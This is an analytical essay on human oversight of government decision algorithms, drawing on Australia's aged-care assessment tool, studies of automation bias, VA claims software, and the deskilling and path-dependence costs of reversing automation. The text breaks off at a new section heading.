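In November 2025 Australia made its Integrated Assessment Tool mandatory for older people who want government-funded help at home. An assessor, often a clinician, interviews the person and records answers about their health and daily life. One algorithm then sets the person's level of funding and another sets their priority in the queue. Under current law, the assessor can't replace either result, even if the assessor thinks it is clinically wrong.

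The software still has an override button, but the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing restricted its use in October 2025. *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), which includes the department's internal papers, shows that assessors may use it only for a few purposes, such as end-of-life care and residential care. For ongoing help at home, the tool's result "must be accepted". Assessors must give a reason for each override, and the department planned to monitor overrides as part of managing its contracts with assessment organisations. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged care single assessment system* puts the value of those contracts at $1.5 billion over five years. Assessors' employers therefore have a strong interest in discouraging overrides, even when an assessor is sure the result is wrong.

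The department had a reasonable argument for this. Funding is limited, and the department wanted people with similar needs to receive similar help. If assessors could raise the level, people with generous assessors would get more and others might wait longer. The department also said that the Aged Care Rules set the criteria for each level and did not allow a different one. But an official had noted in an internal email that the Rules set out only the first two layers of the calculation. The third layer uses regression equations (formulas fitted to data) that the Rules don't contain, so an assessor could not have checked a result using the Rules alone.

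The papers also include a review by the consultancy Taylor Fry of data from a 2023 trial with about 22,000 assessments. Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data could support a system that worked alongside funding assessments without setting funding directly, and said it had not examined whether the system would perform well enough to replace the human decision-maker. The department later used more than 200,000 further assessments to adjust the algorithm. Even so, data that are good enough for advice may not be good enough for decisions that nobody can correct, because no assessor is there to catch unusual cases.

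SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. By July 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review, iTnews reported. Aged Care Guide lists the outcomes of some: reviewers changed or set aside 132 decisions and upheld 92, people withdrew 215 requests, and another 102 had no legal standing. Reviewers therefore changed the result in 59 percent of the cases they decided on substance. The overall error rate is probably much lower, because people who ask for a review are more likely to have received a wrong result, though some frail people may accept a wrong result because they can't face an appeal.

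In April 2026 the department suggested that assessors were to blame if the tool gave a wrong result. Monique Ryan, an independent member of parliament, said this "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Assessors control the answers that go into the tool, so some wrong results may come from wrong answers. But an assessor who can change only the answers might be tempted to exaggerate them until the tool gives the level she thinks is right. That would help her client but corrupt the data the department uses to improve the algorithm.

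The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He recommended changing the law to let officials substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. He did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

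A bill to allow overrides had already passed the Senate on 2 July with the support of the Greens, the opposition Coalition and the independent senator David Pocock (Australian Greens, *Labor's failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, the bill would let assessors overturn a result that understates someone's needs or priority. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that the government voted against the bill and promised its own form of oversight.

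The bill does not appear to have become law, since the Ombudsman found in late October that assessors still had no authority to replace the tool's decisions. A Senate committee has called for an immediate change in the law to allow overrides, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. The government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year. Until the new route opens, an assessor who disagrees with the tool can tell her client to request a review within 28 days, but she can't correct the result herself.

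## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Critics of Australia's aged-care tool want assessors to be able to correct it. Officials who can override a tool will fix some of its mistakes but will sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one, so whether this would improve decisions depends on how good their corrections are.

### Errors corrected and errors added

Let e be the tool's error rate, d the share of its errors that reviewers correct, and f the share of its correct results that they spoil. The error rate after review is:

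final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first part measures the errors that reviewers miss, and the second measures the errors they add. Suppose the tool is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and reviewers correct 40 percent of its errors but wrongly change 2 percent of its correct results. If they review 10,000 decisions, they fix 200 errors and create 190. This leaves ten fewer errors and lowers the error rate from 5 percent to 4.9 percent.

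The table keeps d at 40 percent and f at 2 percent, and changes only the quality of the tool.

| Tool's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors fixed | Errors added | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 160 | 13.6% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 4.9% |
| 2% | 200 | 80 | 196 | 3.2% |

Reviewers who greatly improve the results of an inaccurate tool can therefore worsen those of an accurate one, because they have few errors to fix and many correct results to spoil. With a tool that is wrong 2 percent of the time, these reviewers would have to spoil fewer than about 0.8 percent of correct results to reduce errors overall. People who know a tool is accurate may override it less often, which lowers f but probably lowers d as well.

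The formula also counts all errors equally. If the 200 corrections were mostly wrongful denials and the 190 new errors were mostly undeserved awards, claimants would be much better off even though the error rate had barely changed. An agency can aim for this by having staff review only refusals, as Medicare's WISeR trial does. Reviewers then cannot turn a correct approval into a refusal.

To measure d and f, an agency needs to know the right answers. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains why that is difficult in disputes about fairness. A company may test its hiring software against one statistical measure of fairness, while the person overseeing it has to apply European discrimination law, which relies more on context and judges' intuition. If she accepts a doubtful result, it is hard to prove that the software unduly influenced her. Many benefits decisions are easier to check,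 at least when they depend on a date or a sum of money.

### The Colorado trial

In March 2026, Magesh and colleagues published the full results of their trial with Colorado's unemployment insurance adjudicators. When someone quits a job and claims benefits, the adjudicator often has to ask the claimant or the former employer for more detail. Many adjudicators keep spreadsheets of their own questions, which they paste and edit for each claim.

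The researchers built a tool to speed this up. One language model read the claim and suggested topics to ask about, such as an accusation that the worker had fallen asleep on a night shift. The adjudicator chose topics or typed instructions, and a second model drafted questions that she could edit, delete or add to. Both models were small, partly because the claims data could not leave the state's secure system. The researchers trained the second model on 46,000 examples from adjudicators whom managers considered among the most experienced.

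Eight adjudicators worked through a pool of 200 real past claims, ten a week, using the tool one week and working without it the next. The researchers gave each claim to four adjudicators, two with the tool and two without. This produced 788 drafts, slightly fewer than planned because one adjudicator was promoted partway through. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared pairs of drafts for the same claim, without knowing who or what wrote them.

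All eight adjudicators called the tool useful and said they would use it at least sometimes, but only half thought it saved time. On average, it saved four seconds per claim, which could easily be due to chance. It saved time on claims that were already quick, but on complex ones the adjudicators spent the saved time editing. They also asked slightly more questions with the tool, an average of 4.3 rather than 3.8.

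| Comparison | Pairs compared | Which draft reviewers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudicator with the tool or without it | 750 | No significant difference |
| Model's unedited draft or the questions originally sent | 90 | Model 54%, original 31% |
| Trial adjudicator without the tool or the questions originally sent | 105 | Trial adjudicator 56%, original 26% |
| Adjudicator with the tool or the model's unedited draft | 202 | Adjudicator with the tool, clearly |

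The model's lead over the original questions may be due to chance. If reviewers had no preference, a gap that large would still occur about one time in ten.

Magesh and colleagues offer three explanations for why a model that seemed to beat the old process didn't help the people using it. The participants, whom the agency chose, may have been better than the average adjudicator. They may have benefited from having no backlog and seeing all the relevant information on one screen. They may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a trial (the Hawthorne effect). Any of these would explain why questions from adjudicators without the tool were also better than the original ones. The trial can't separate these explanations, but if working conditions were the main reason, Colorado might improve its questions about as much without the tool, by giving staff more time and putting the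 relevant information on one screen.

The adjudicators improved the model's drafts, and the reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions. The adjudicators sent 22 percent of the drafts unchanged and discarded only 1 percent. These results are encouraging, but they don't provide a value for d or f, because an editor can improve a question that was never wrong and the researchers did not follow the claims through to a decision on benefits.

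The sign that the tool may reduce variation between adjudicators comes from two people, who said it often suggested topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred their colleagues' drafts to theirs when the tool wasn't used, but this gap disappeared when it was. A tool that brings weaker adjudicators up to the level of the others would reduce "benefits roulette", and it might help most when an agency has to hire hundreds of beginners in a recession. But two people are too few to show that the tool does this, especially since the researchers singled them out based on their own survey answers.

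### Which advice people follow

Automation bias would keep d low, because officials would follow the machine even when other evidence contradicted it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this bias by showing people a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. They told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. They found no automation bias.

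In a second experiment they found selective adherence. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants found neither bias. The researchers suggest that officials were more wary because of a recent scandal over discrimination in Dutch childcare benefits.

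Dutch police officers behaved more like the participants in the second experiment. In *'Just like I thought'*, officers using a realistic mock system for predictive policing trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuition. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. An officer like this will override the software when her intuition disagrees with it, which will correct some errors and introduce others. She will miss errors that come from a prejudice she shares with the software.

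The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. About a third received no AI advice, another third received advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

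The warning seems to have had little effect, since the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. The fair model reduced gender bias in their choices but not nationality bias. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission team that worked on the study, wrote that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice, which is consistent with their giving both models equally little weight.

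The payments in the experiment may explain part of this. Professionals earned more if the applicant they chose did well at a task, and the discriminatory model predicted more accurately in the researchers' tests, so they lost nothing by discriminating. Real employers face similar pressures, though, and participants in follow-up interviews said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness. They also asked for better guidance on when to override the model.

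### Judges who override often

Some American judges see a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or commit another crime. Reviewing research on these scores in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) found no sign that judges relied on them too much. Several studies found that judges often overrode them. In one study of sentencing in Virginia, the tool's influence declined over time.

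But frequent overrides don't necessarily improve decisions. In the first randomised trial in a real court, covering 1,891 cases, judges followed the recommendations 70 percent of the time. They did not differ significantly from judges who had no score in how often they wrongly expected a new offence or wrongly ruled one out. In a 2019 laboratory experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, people who saw a risk score made better predictions than people who didn't, but still did significantly worse than the score alone. The score also influenced predictions about Black and white defendants differently when the risk was high.

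Judges' performance varies widely around the average. In a study of 62 judges, Angelova and colleagues found that some beat the algorithm and others did worse, though both groups used information that it lacked. The judges who beat the algorithm were less likely to release people whose cases involved violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse tended to jail defendants with out-of-state addresses, although an address is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

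Claims officials may behave differently from judges. A judge has high status, hears lawyers for both sides and can reject a score without justifying it to a production manager. She may also depart from a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, since a sentence is meant to punish as well as prevent crime. So the court studies can't show whether a VA rater with a daily target relies too much on her software.

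### Checking a language model's answers

Few experiments have studied caseworkers using language models. *Due Process on Hold* (2026), a paper on food-stamp call centres, mentions a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped caseworkers answer factual questions when it was accurate. It is therefore important to know what happens when the chatbot is wrong.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 192 people recruited online. The researchers chose hard questions on which GPT-4, a 2023 model, was right 75 percent of the time, and told participants that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments did not improve their accuracy overall, but it did help when the model was wrong.

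In a second experiment, participants could check the model's answers online. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. A caseworker who looks up a rule to check a draft may also become more confident in its errors if she searches for support and stops when she finds it. Unlike the participants, who lacked expertise in the subjects, she does know her state's rules.

Recchia and colleagues also cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people usually made the results worse, as in the last row of the table on error rates. Combinations also tended to do better at creating content than at making decisions, which may be one reason the Colorado adjudicators could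 improve the model's drafts.

People are still likely to be better than a model at some parts of reviewing a complicated file. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reports on work with a large Canadian child welfare agency. Language models could trace themes through a family's case, but they couldn't correctly pick out the notes that were relevant to the family's goals, especially in complex cases. A social worker who read only the notes a model had selected could not correct that mistake.

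### The blood-pressure reading that wasn't on the sheet

This happened to at least one rater who used VA's blood-pressure summary sheets. VA had chosen high blood pressure as the first condition for the software because its rating rules are objective. The rater had to find the "predominant" reading, meaning the most common or prevailing one. VA OIG examined 60 of the 183 claims that staff decided with the sheets between December 2021 and September 2022.

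One of the faulty sheets listed oxygen levels as blood-pressure readings and included a reading from 1902, 57 years before the veteran was born. A careful rater would notice that, but couldn't tell from the sheet alone that a reading was missing. In another claim, the sheet showed two readings from the same day, one high enough for a larger payment, but omitted a third, lower reading that was in the veteran's medical records. The rater appeared to have used only the two on the sheet, and granted an increase that the evidence did not support.

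Raters told the inspectors that they might rely on the sheet alone, despite its warning to search the records themselves. The warning also defeated much of the purpose of the software, since a rater who followed it had to repeat the whole search.

VA OIG mostly blamed unclear guidance, rather than the sheets, for the 27 percent of decisions that were wrong. In a December 2021 email, a project leader told staff that one reading could be enough, although VA's manual required three in a medical examination. When VA later rechecked 35 claims decided on a single reading, 27 needed correction. In these cases, the reviewers may have been following instructions.

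VA's lawyers had seen little risk in using one reading because, they reasoned, the rater must "meticulously" review all the evidence, whatever the sheet showed. They were therefore relying on the manual search that the software was supposed to reduce.

VA's quality staff, who checked the sheets, did even worse than the raters. They reviewed 167 sheets and reported 100 percent accuracy, including for sheets in which the inspectors found faults. A contractor then reviewed 37 sheets and found errors in every one. The project's leaders had known of problems since January 2022 but did not question the perfect score. One of them later suggested that the quality staff had lacked expertise in automation.

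### Green's case against relying on oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that governments' safeguards depend on oversight that people are mostly unable to provide. Green, who also ran the risk-score experiment with Chen, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and others call for more, such as "meaningful" human review.

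His first objection is that these policies rarely cite evidence that oversight works, and most research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies require. His second, which follows from the first, is that an agency can adopt a tool it would otherwise have to reject if everyone believes an official will catch the errors. When the tool fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the official. Australia's health department did something similar when it suggested that assessors were responsible for wrong results from a tool they couldn't override.

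Newer evidence supports part of his argument. Colorado's adjudicators improved the drafts they reviewed, and judges don't seem to defer blindly to risk scores, so it would be too strong to say that people can't oversee algorithms. But the judges' overrides didn't reduce errors in the randomised trial, and the VA lawyers' reasoning shows how a duty to review made a tool look safer than it was.

Green proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for a high-stakes decision. The justification would have to include evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. The public would have to be able to review it, and the agency could not use the algorithm until the justification had been approved.

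Colorado's experience suggests that such tests are possible, though they take experienced staff away from a backlog. A more serious problem is that Green's rule could block a useful tool. Suppose officials working alone are wrong in 10 percent of cases, the tool is wrong in 2 percent, and human review doesn't reduce the tool's errors. Under his rule the agency couldn't adopt the tool, because its oversight doesn't work, so claimants would still face the 10 percent error rate. Green could reply that some decisions need a person who can respond to unusual circumstances, even if the tool is more accurate on average. That argument is persuasive for decisions such as removing a child from her family, but less so for calculating the start date of a pension.

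### What might make review work

An agency could have officials decide each case before they see the tool's answer. Recchia and colleagues cite work that recommends delaying a system's advice to reduce confirmation bias. Suppose the decision is yes or no, the official is wrong in 10 percent of cases and the tool in 5 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 14 percent of cases. In another 0.5 percent they will both be wrong, and nobody will notice because their answers match.

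A second official might settle those disagreements better than the one who first decided the case, since the Dutch police officers mostly accepted advice that agreed with them. Always siding with the tool would be right in 68 percent of the disagreements, so the second official has to be right more often than that to improve on the tool. If she is right in 80 percent, the final error rate is 3.3 percent, compared with 5 percent for the tool alone. But the first official must still decide every case in full, so the tool saves no time. An agency might use a second official this way only for difficult cases, or for a random tenth of its work.

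An agency can measure d, the share of errors its reviewers catch, more cheaply by planting errors in the cases they review. If it plants 200 errors and its staff catch 80, they probably catch between 33 and 47 percent of errors of that kind. If VA had planted errors in a few blood-pressure sheets, it would have learned within days that its quality staff were missing errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using cases known to be wrong to train overseers too, and making sure that overriding the algorithm doesn't damage their careers, though this is advice and not an experimental finding.

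Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, however, and officials who expect traps may start overriding correct results. The agency would need to check their overrides too; otherwise it might raise both d and f. It must also remove every planted error before a letter goes out.

Random audits find real errors if the sample is large enough. VA's ordinary quality checks covered three of the 183 blood-pressure decisions and found nothing wrong. If 27 percent of the decisions were wrong, three random checks would find no errors about 39 percent of the time. The auditors also need to be independent of the tool. Colorado's blind comparisons are a good model, because a reviewer who doesn't know which draft came from the software can't favour it or mark it down.

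Lower caseloads would probably also help. Recchia and colleagues cite a review that found automation bias gets worse when people have more to think about. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches like looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or concentrating on borderline grades.

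An agency could organise its reviews in the same way. Suppose the tool that makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions marks 2,000 cases as doubtful, and those cases contain 400 of the errors. If officials review only those cases, they can spend five times as long on each. Suppose they now correct 70 percent of the errors they see and still spoil 2 percent of the correct results. They would fix 280 errors and add 32, which would lower the error rate to about 2.5 percent, compared with 4.9 percent when they hurried through all 10,000.

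This works only if the tool flags as uncertain the cases it is likely to get wrong. A program with a faulty rule may apply it without flagging any uncertainty, as Arkansas's software did when it recorded that an amputee had no foot problems. Officials would therefore still need to read a random sample of the 8,000 cases that the tool classifies as easy.

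## Lost expertise, old systems and the cost of reversal

An official can check a sample of a tool's decisions only if she could have decided those cases herself. When an agency first adopts a tool, most of its staff can do this because they learned the job before the agency had it. Cuéllar worried about a later stage, when the agency might want to stop using the tool but has too few people left who can do the work. He relied on the idea of path dependence, which comes from economics.

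### Why typists still use QWERTY

The best-known example is the keyboard. Christopher Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys of his typewriter so that its metal arms would jam less often, as David recounts in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). By the 1890s other machines had overcome the jamming, and some had a more sensible layout. But touch typing had developed on Remington's QWERTY machines. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that most offices had.

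David identified three conditions behind this. The keyboard had to match the typist's habits, every new QWERTY typist made the layout more useful to employers, and a typist who had learned one layout couldn't cheaply learn another. Manufacturers could change their keys at little cost, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

People's skills may be the hardest investment to replace in an agency, too. Experienced examiners make it easy to keep deciding cases by hand. Once they leave, the remaining staff know only how to work with the software, and their skills become a reason to keep it.

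The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a series of sensible choices can lead to a poor result. Puffert's *Path Dependence* reproduces an example from Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Technique A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 for every ten people who adopt it. Technique B is worth only 4 at first but gains 3 for every ten. Each newcomer compares their current values and picks A. After 90 people have chosen A, it is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it instead. Nobody switches alone, because the first user of B would still get only 4.

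A small incentive may not be enough to reverse a choice that most people have already made. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once nearly everyone drives on the left, a modest payment won't persuade one driver to switch to the right.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, applied the idea of path dependence to government. He reserves the term for processes in which a path becomes harder to leave the longer one stays on it. He takes four causes from Arthur: high set-up costs, skills that people gain through use, the benefit of doing what others do, and the expectation that others will keep doing it. All four could apply to a decision tool that an agency has paid for and its staff have learned, especially if other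 offices rely on its documents and suppliers expect to build the next version.

Pierson thinks politics corrects such mistakes less readily than markets do. A company with a bad system may lose customers to a rival, but a disabled worker can't take her Social Security claim to another agency. Politicians also tend to plan only as far as the next election, and a new examiner may take longer than that to learn the job.

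The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis dispute much of this. According to Puffert, they found that David had relied on dubious experiments to show that the rival Dvorak keyboard was superior, and they cited studies that put its advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. They also argue that if a switch is worth its cost, somebody will usually find a way to profit from making it. Puffert replies that people often can't foresee which path will turn out better.

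Unlike the typists, an agency can order all its staff to change at once. If it still keeps a poor system, it may be right that switching would cost more than it would gain, but switching might have been much cheaper a few years earlier.

### How a tool replaces the people who used it

At first, the software and the staff complement each other. In The Regulatory Review, Cuéllar gives the example of approving specialised drugs, where expert systems could analyse more and more of the information as genetics advances. The agency's scientists would still understand the analysis and would probably do better work with it. The same is true of an examiner whose search tool finds a medical record in seconds.

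The tool then lets fewer people do the same work. The agency can save money without dismissing anyone by leaving posts empty when people retire. But retirees are often the people who know most, and some of what they know, like the questions in the Colorado adjudicators' own spreadsheets, isn't in any manual.

Newcomers also learn from a different set of cases. A trainee might once have decided 500 claims in her first year, 400 of them straightforward. If software now settles the straightforward ones, a new trainee may never learn what an ordinary back injury looks like in a file, which makes it harder for her to notice an unusual one. She could perhaps learn faster from 500 difficult claims than from 100, but only if an experienced colleague has time to review them with her.

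Delegation also changes the agency's records. If the tool settles 80 percent of claims for five years, 80 percent of the files from those years will record its decisions. A replacement trained on those files will mostly learn to copy the old system. The other 20 percent record human judgment, but they are the difficult cases, so they provide little evidence of how a person would have decided an ordinary one.

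Knowledge of the rules moves from staff into the code. When a regulation changed, experienced staff used to work out what it meant for their cases. Now a programmer may do that, and the staff see a new screen. An examiner who has only ever used eCAT, the Social Security tool that Talbert criticised, might not know that the regulation allows reasoning its screens leave out. If a contractor wrote the code, the knowledge may be outside the agency.

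Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that officials act rationally in relying on a polished draft if approving it takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it, and that this reliance tends to last. Niu compares this with imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but depended on others to sort and draft documents. Under the Tang dynasty, eunuchs who began as messengers came to choose which reports the emperor saw first. This is a good analogy for software that selects evidence, but it is not evidence of how such software affects officials. Niu's statistics cover how often AI failures become public in different countries, not what officials know.

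### An agency that stops hiring

Take an agency with 200 experienced adjudicators. It introduces a decision tool and stops hiring, and 10 percent of the adjudicators leave each year. After t years, the number left is:

200 × 0.9^t

That is about 118 after five years and 70 after ten.

If the agency needed all 200 adjudicators to decide its cases without the tool, going back would cost $5 million for new forms and procedures, plus $200,000 to recruit and train each missing adjudicator. It would also prevent some wrong decisions, a benefit worth $3 million a year after subtracting the extra salaries.

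Going back makes sense if the present value of the gain exceeds the cost of switching, a condition set out in *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*. Money received later counts for less in present value, so at a discount rate of 5 percent, $3 million a year for ten years is worth about $23.2 million today.

| Years since the tool arrived | Experienced adjudicators left | Adjudicators to replace | Cost of going back | Is it worth it? |
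|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 0 | $5.0 million | Yes |
| 3 | 146 | 54 | $15.8 million | Yes |
| 5 | 118 | 82 | $21.4 million | Yes |
| 6 | 106 | 94 | $23.8 million | No |
| 10 | 70 | 130 | $31.0 million | No |

From the sixth year, the agency is better off keeping the tool, even though the tool has not improved and its mistakes do as much harm as before. A gain of about $650,000 a year would have justified going back in the first year, but by the tenth the gain would have to be about $4 million a year.

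Going back also takes longer the later the agency starts. If each experienced adjudicator can train one newcomer at a time and training takes two years, then after five years the 118 who remain can train all 82 replacements at once. After ten years, only 70 remain to train 130 replacements, so the last 60 finish four years after training begins. Experienced adjudicators also have less time for claims while they are training newcomers.

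The result depends heavily on the cost of training. At $50,000 a person, going back after ten years would cost $11.5 million and would still be worthwhile. So path dependence should be weak for work that takes a few months to learn, and strong for work that takes years to learn.

The agency could avoid much of the problem by continuing to hire. If it always kept at least 150 people, going back would never cost more than $15 million. But by the tenth year it would employ 80 more people than in the table, at $100,000 each, or $8 million a year. They could offset this expense by doing other useful work. Otherwise, a finance director who had bought the tool to save on salaries would probably refuse to pay it.

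### Do skills fade when software does the work?

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the routine work and leave a human operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But the operator's skills fade without practice, and the situations that require a takeover are likely to be unusual. Bainbridge also noted that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned by running it manually, which later operators would never do. Her argument was based on industry, though, and she didn't measure how fast the skills disappear.

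In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues tried to measure this in medicine. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centres introduced AI to help detect adenomas, the doctors found at least one in 28.4 percent of examinations. In the next three months, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without the AI, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning.

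The doctors may have relied on the AI and become less observant, but they were also busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 after the centres introduced the AI. The centres also didn't assign patients at random, so the two groups may have differed.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the AI and 27.2 percent after the researchers removed it. The margin of error includes a fall of about five percentage points, so the trial can't exclude a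 moderate loss of skill.

The seven less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but showed no clear gain or loss afterwards. By contrast, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI later performed better examinations, though it covered only six doctors and relied on past records.

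Experiments on learning have found losses more often. In Liu, Christian and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 585 people worked on fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the assistant solved 71 percent of these, and the others solved 77 percent. In an earlier version the gap was 17 percentage points, but the rules for excluding participants may have exaggerated it.

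How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who mainly asked it for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems, compared with 76 percent for those who asked for hints. Participants chose how to use it, so the first group may have been less interested to begin with. The experiment also took only about 15 minutes and paid nothing extra for correct answers, whereas an adjudicator has a job at stake.

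Longer or more realistic tasks have produced similar results. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned something new with or without AI. The AI group wasn't significantly faster and scored 17 percent lower on a later test without AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes another trial, in which about 1,000 high-school students took part. Those who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48 percent better during practice but 17 percent worse in the exam. Liu and colleagues note that a tutor designed to support learning avoided part of this harm.

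AI can also help people learn if they still do the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI commented on their attempts, and they improved a great deal. In a study of logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), later skill depended more on how much people reasoned for themselves than on how often they asked for help. An agency could therefore have trainees decide a claim before they see the tool's answer.

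None of these studies examined government casework or measured adjudicators' skills. The effect on adjudicators could be larger, because the Polish doctors continued to examine patients, while officials may stop deciding ordinary claims altogether if software settles them. It could also be smaller, because an official who has forgotten a rule can look it up.

The closest evidence from an agency is about new staff at VA, which added more than 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024. According to The War Horse, VA's accuracy on individual medical issues was close to 97 percent in spring 2022, fell to 90 percent by the end of the Biden administration, and had recovered to about 94 percent by spring 2026. Some people blame the fall on the time the new staff needed to learn, but the cause isn't certain, because a new law had also made millions more veterans eligible and VA was introducing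 new software during the same period. If inexperience caused much of the fall, an agency that rebuilds its workforce should expect a few years of worse decisions, which the staffing example leaves out.

### Old code and outside suppliers

Old systems can persist for reasons that have little to do with skills. For example, Puffert notes that most of the world's railways use a track width that comes from horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle, although none of the early track or rolling stock is still in use. The width survived because new wagons had to fit the existing track and new track had to fit the existing wagons.

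Benefits software can grow in the same way. A program that checks eligibility may read an old database and send its results to separate programs for payments and letters. When the agency replaces one of these parts, the new part has to work with the others, so some of the old design survives.

The Government Accountability Office reported in 2019 that the ten federal systems most in need of modernisation were between 8 and 51 years old. Several used COBOL, a programming language from 1959. Agencies were spending about 80 percent of their IT budgets on running and maintaining existing systems, which left little for replacements. The same office had reported in 2016 that Social Security was rehiring retired employees to maintain its COBOL programs, which works only while there are retirees willing to come back. An agency can therefore lose the people who understand its software as well as those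 who understand its cases.

If a supplier builds the system, the agency may never have had that knowledge. VA's Automated Decision Support, for example, is part of a $485 million contract with IBM. A new supplier would have to learn how the system handles more than 170 diagnostic codes, which would give IBM leverage in negotiating its next contract. An agency can protect itself by owning the code and written rules, though it still needs employees who can read them.

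Texas tried to outsource both its benefits software and the work of its eligibility staff, and it could drop the contractor more easily than it could replace the staff or the software. In 2005 it signed an $899 million contract with a group led by Accenture to process benefit applications and run call centres, and planned to cut thousands of its own eligibility workers. Many of them left before their jobs were due to end. A pilot began in two counties in January 2006, but applications piled up and the state suspended the expansion within months. By the time it ended the contract in March 2007, it was short of experienced workers. It kept its eligibility software, TIERS, and extended it to the whole state over the next few years.

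### Social Security's staff losses

By August 2026, Social Security had lost nearly 8,000 more employees than it had hired since President Trump took office, according to IBTimes UK. The agency had announced in February 2025 that it would shrink from about 57,000 employees to 50,000 as part of the administration's wider cuts. The departures therefore seem to have little to do with software, and they are not evidence that AI replaced anyone.

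They also don't show how much expertise in deciding claims the agency has lost. The total covers all kinds of jobs and leaves out the state employees who make the first decision on a disability claim. The backlog of first-time claims grew between late June and the end of September, but the agency's updates don't link this to staffing, and first decisions were faster than a year earlier.

The losses could still make Social Security more dependent on software. In Cuéllar's account, expertise declines after a tool arrives. But an agency might also lose staff for political reasons and then rely on a tool because nobody is available to do the work. Either way, it would have trouble going back to human decisions. Similar concerns have come up at VA. Officials there said in July 2026 that AI would not replace claims processors, while Democrats worried about staffing levels, Robles reported in *AI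 won't replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (2026).

### Systems that governments have abandoned

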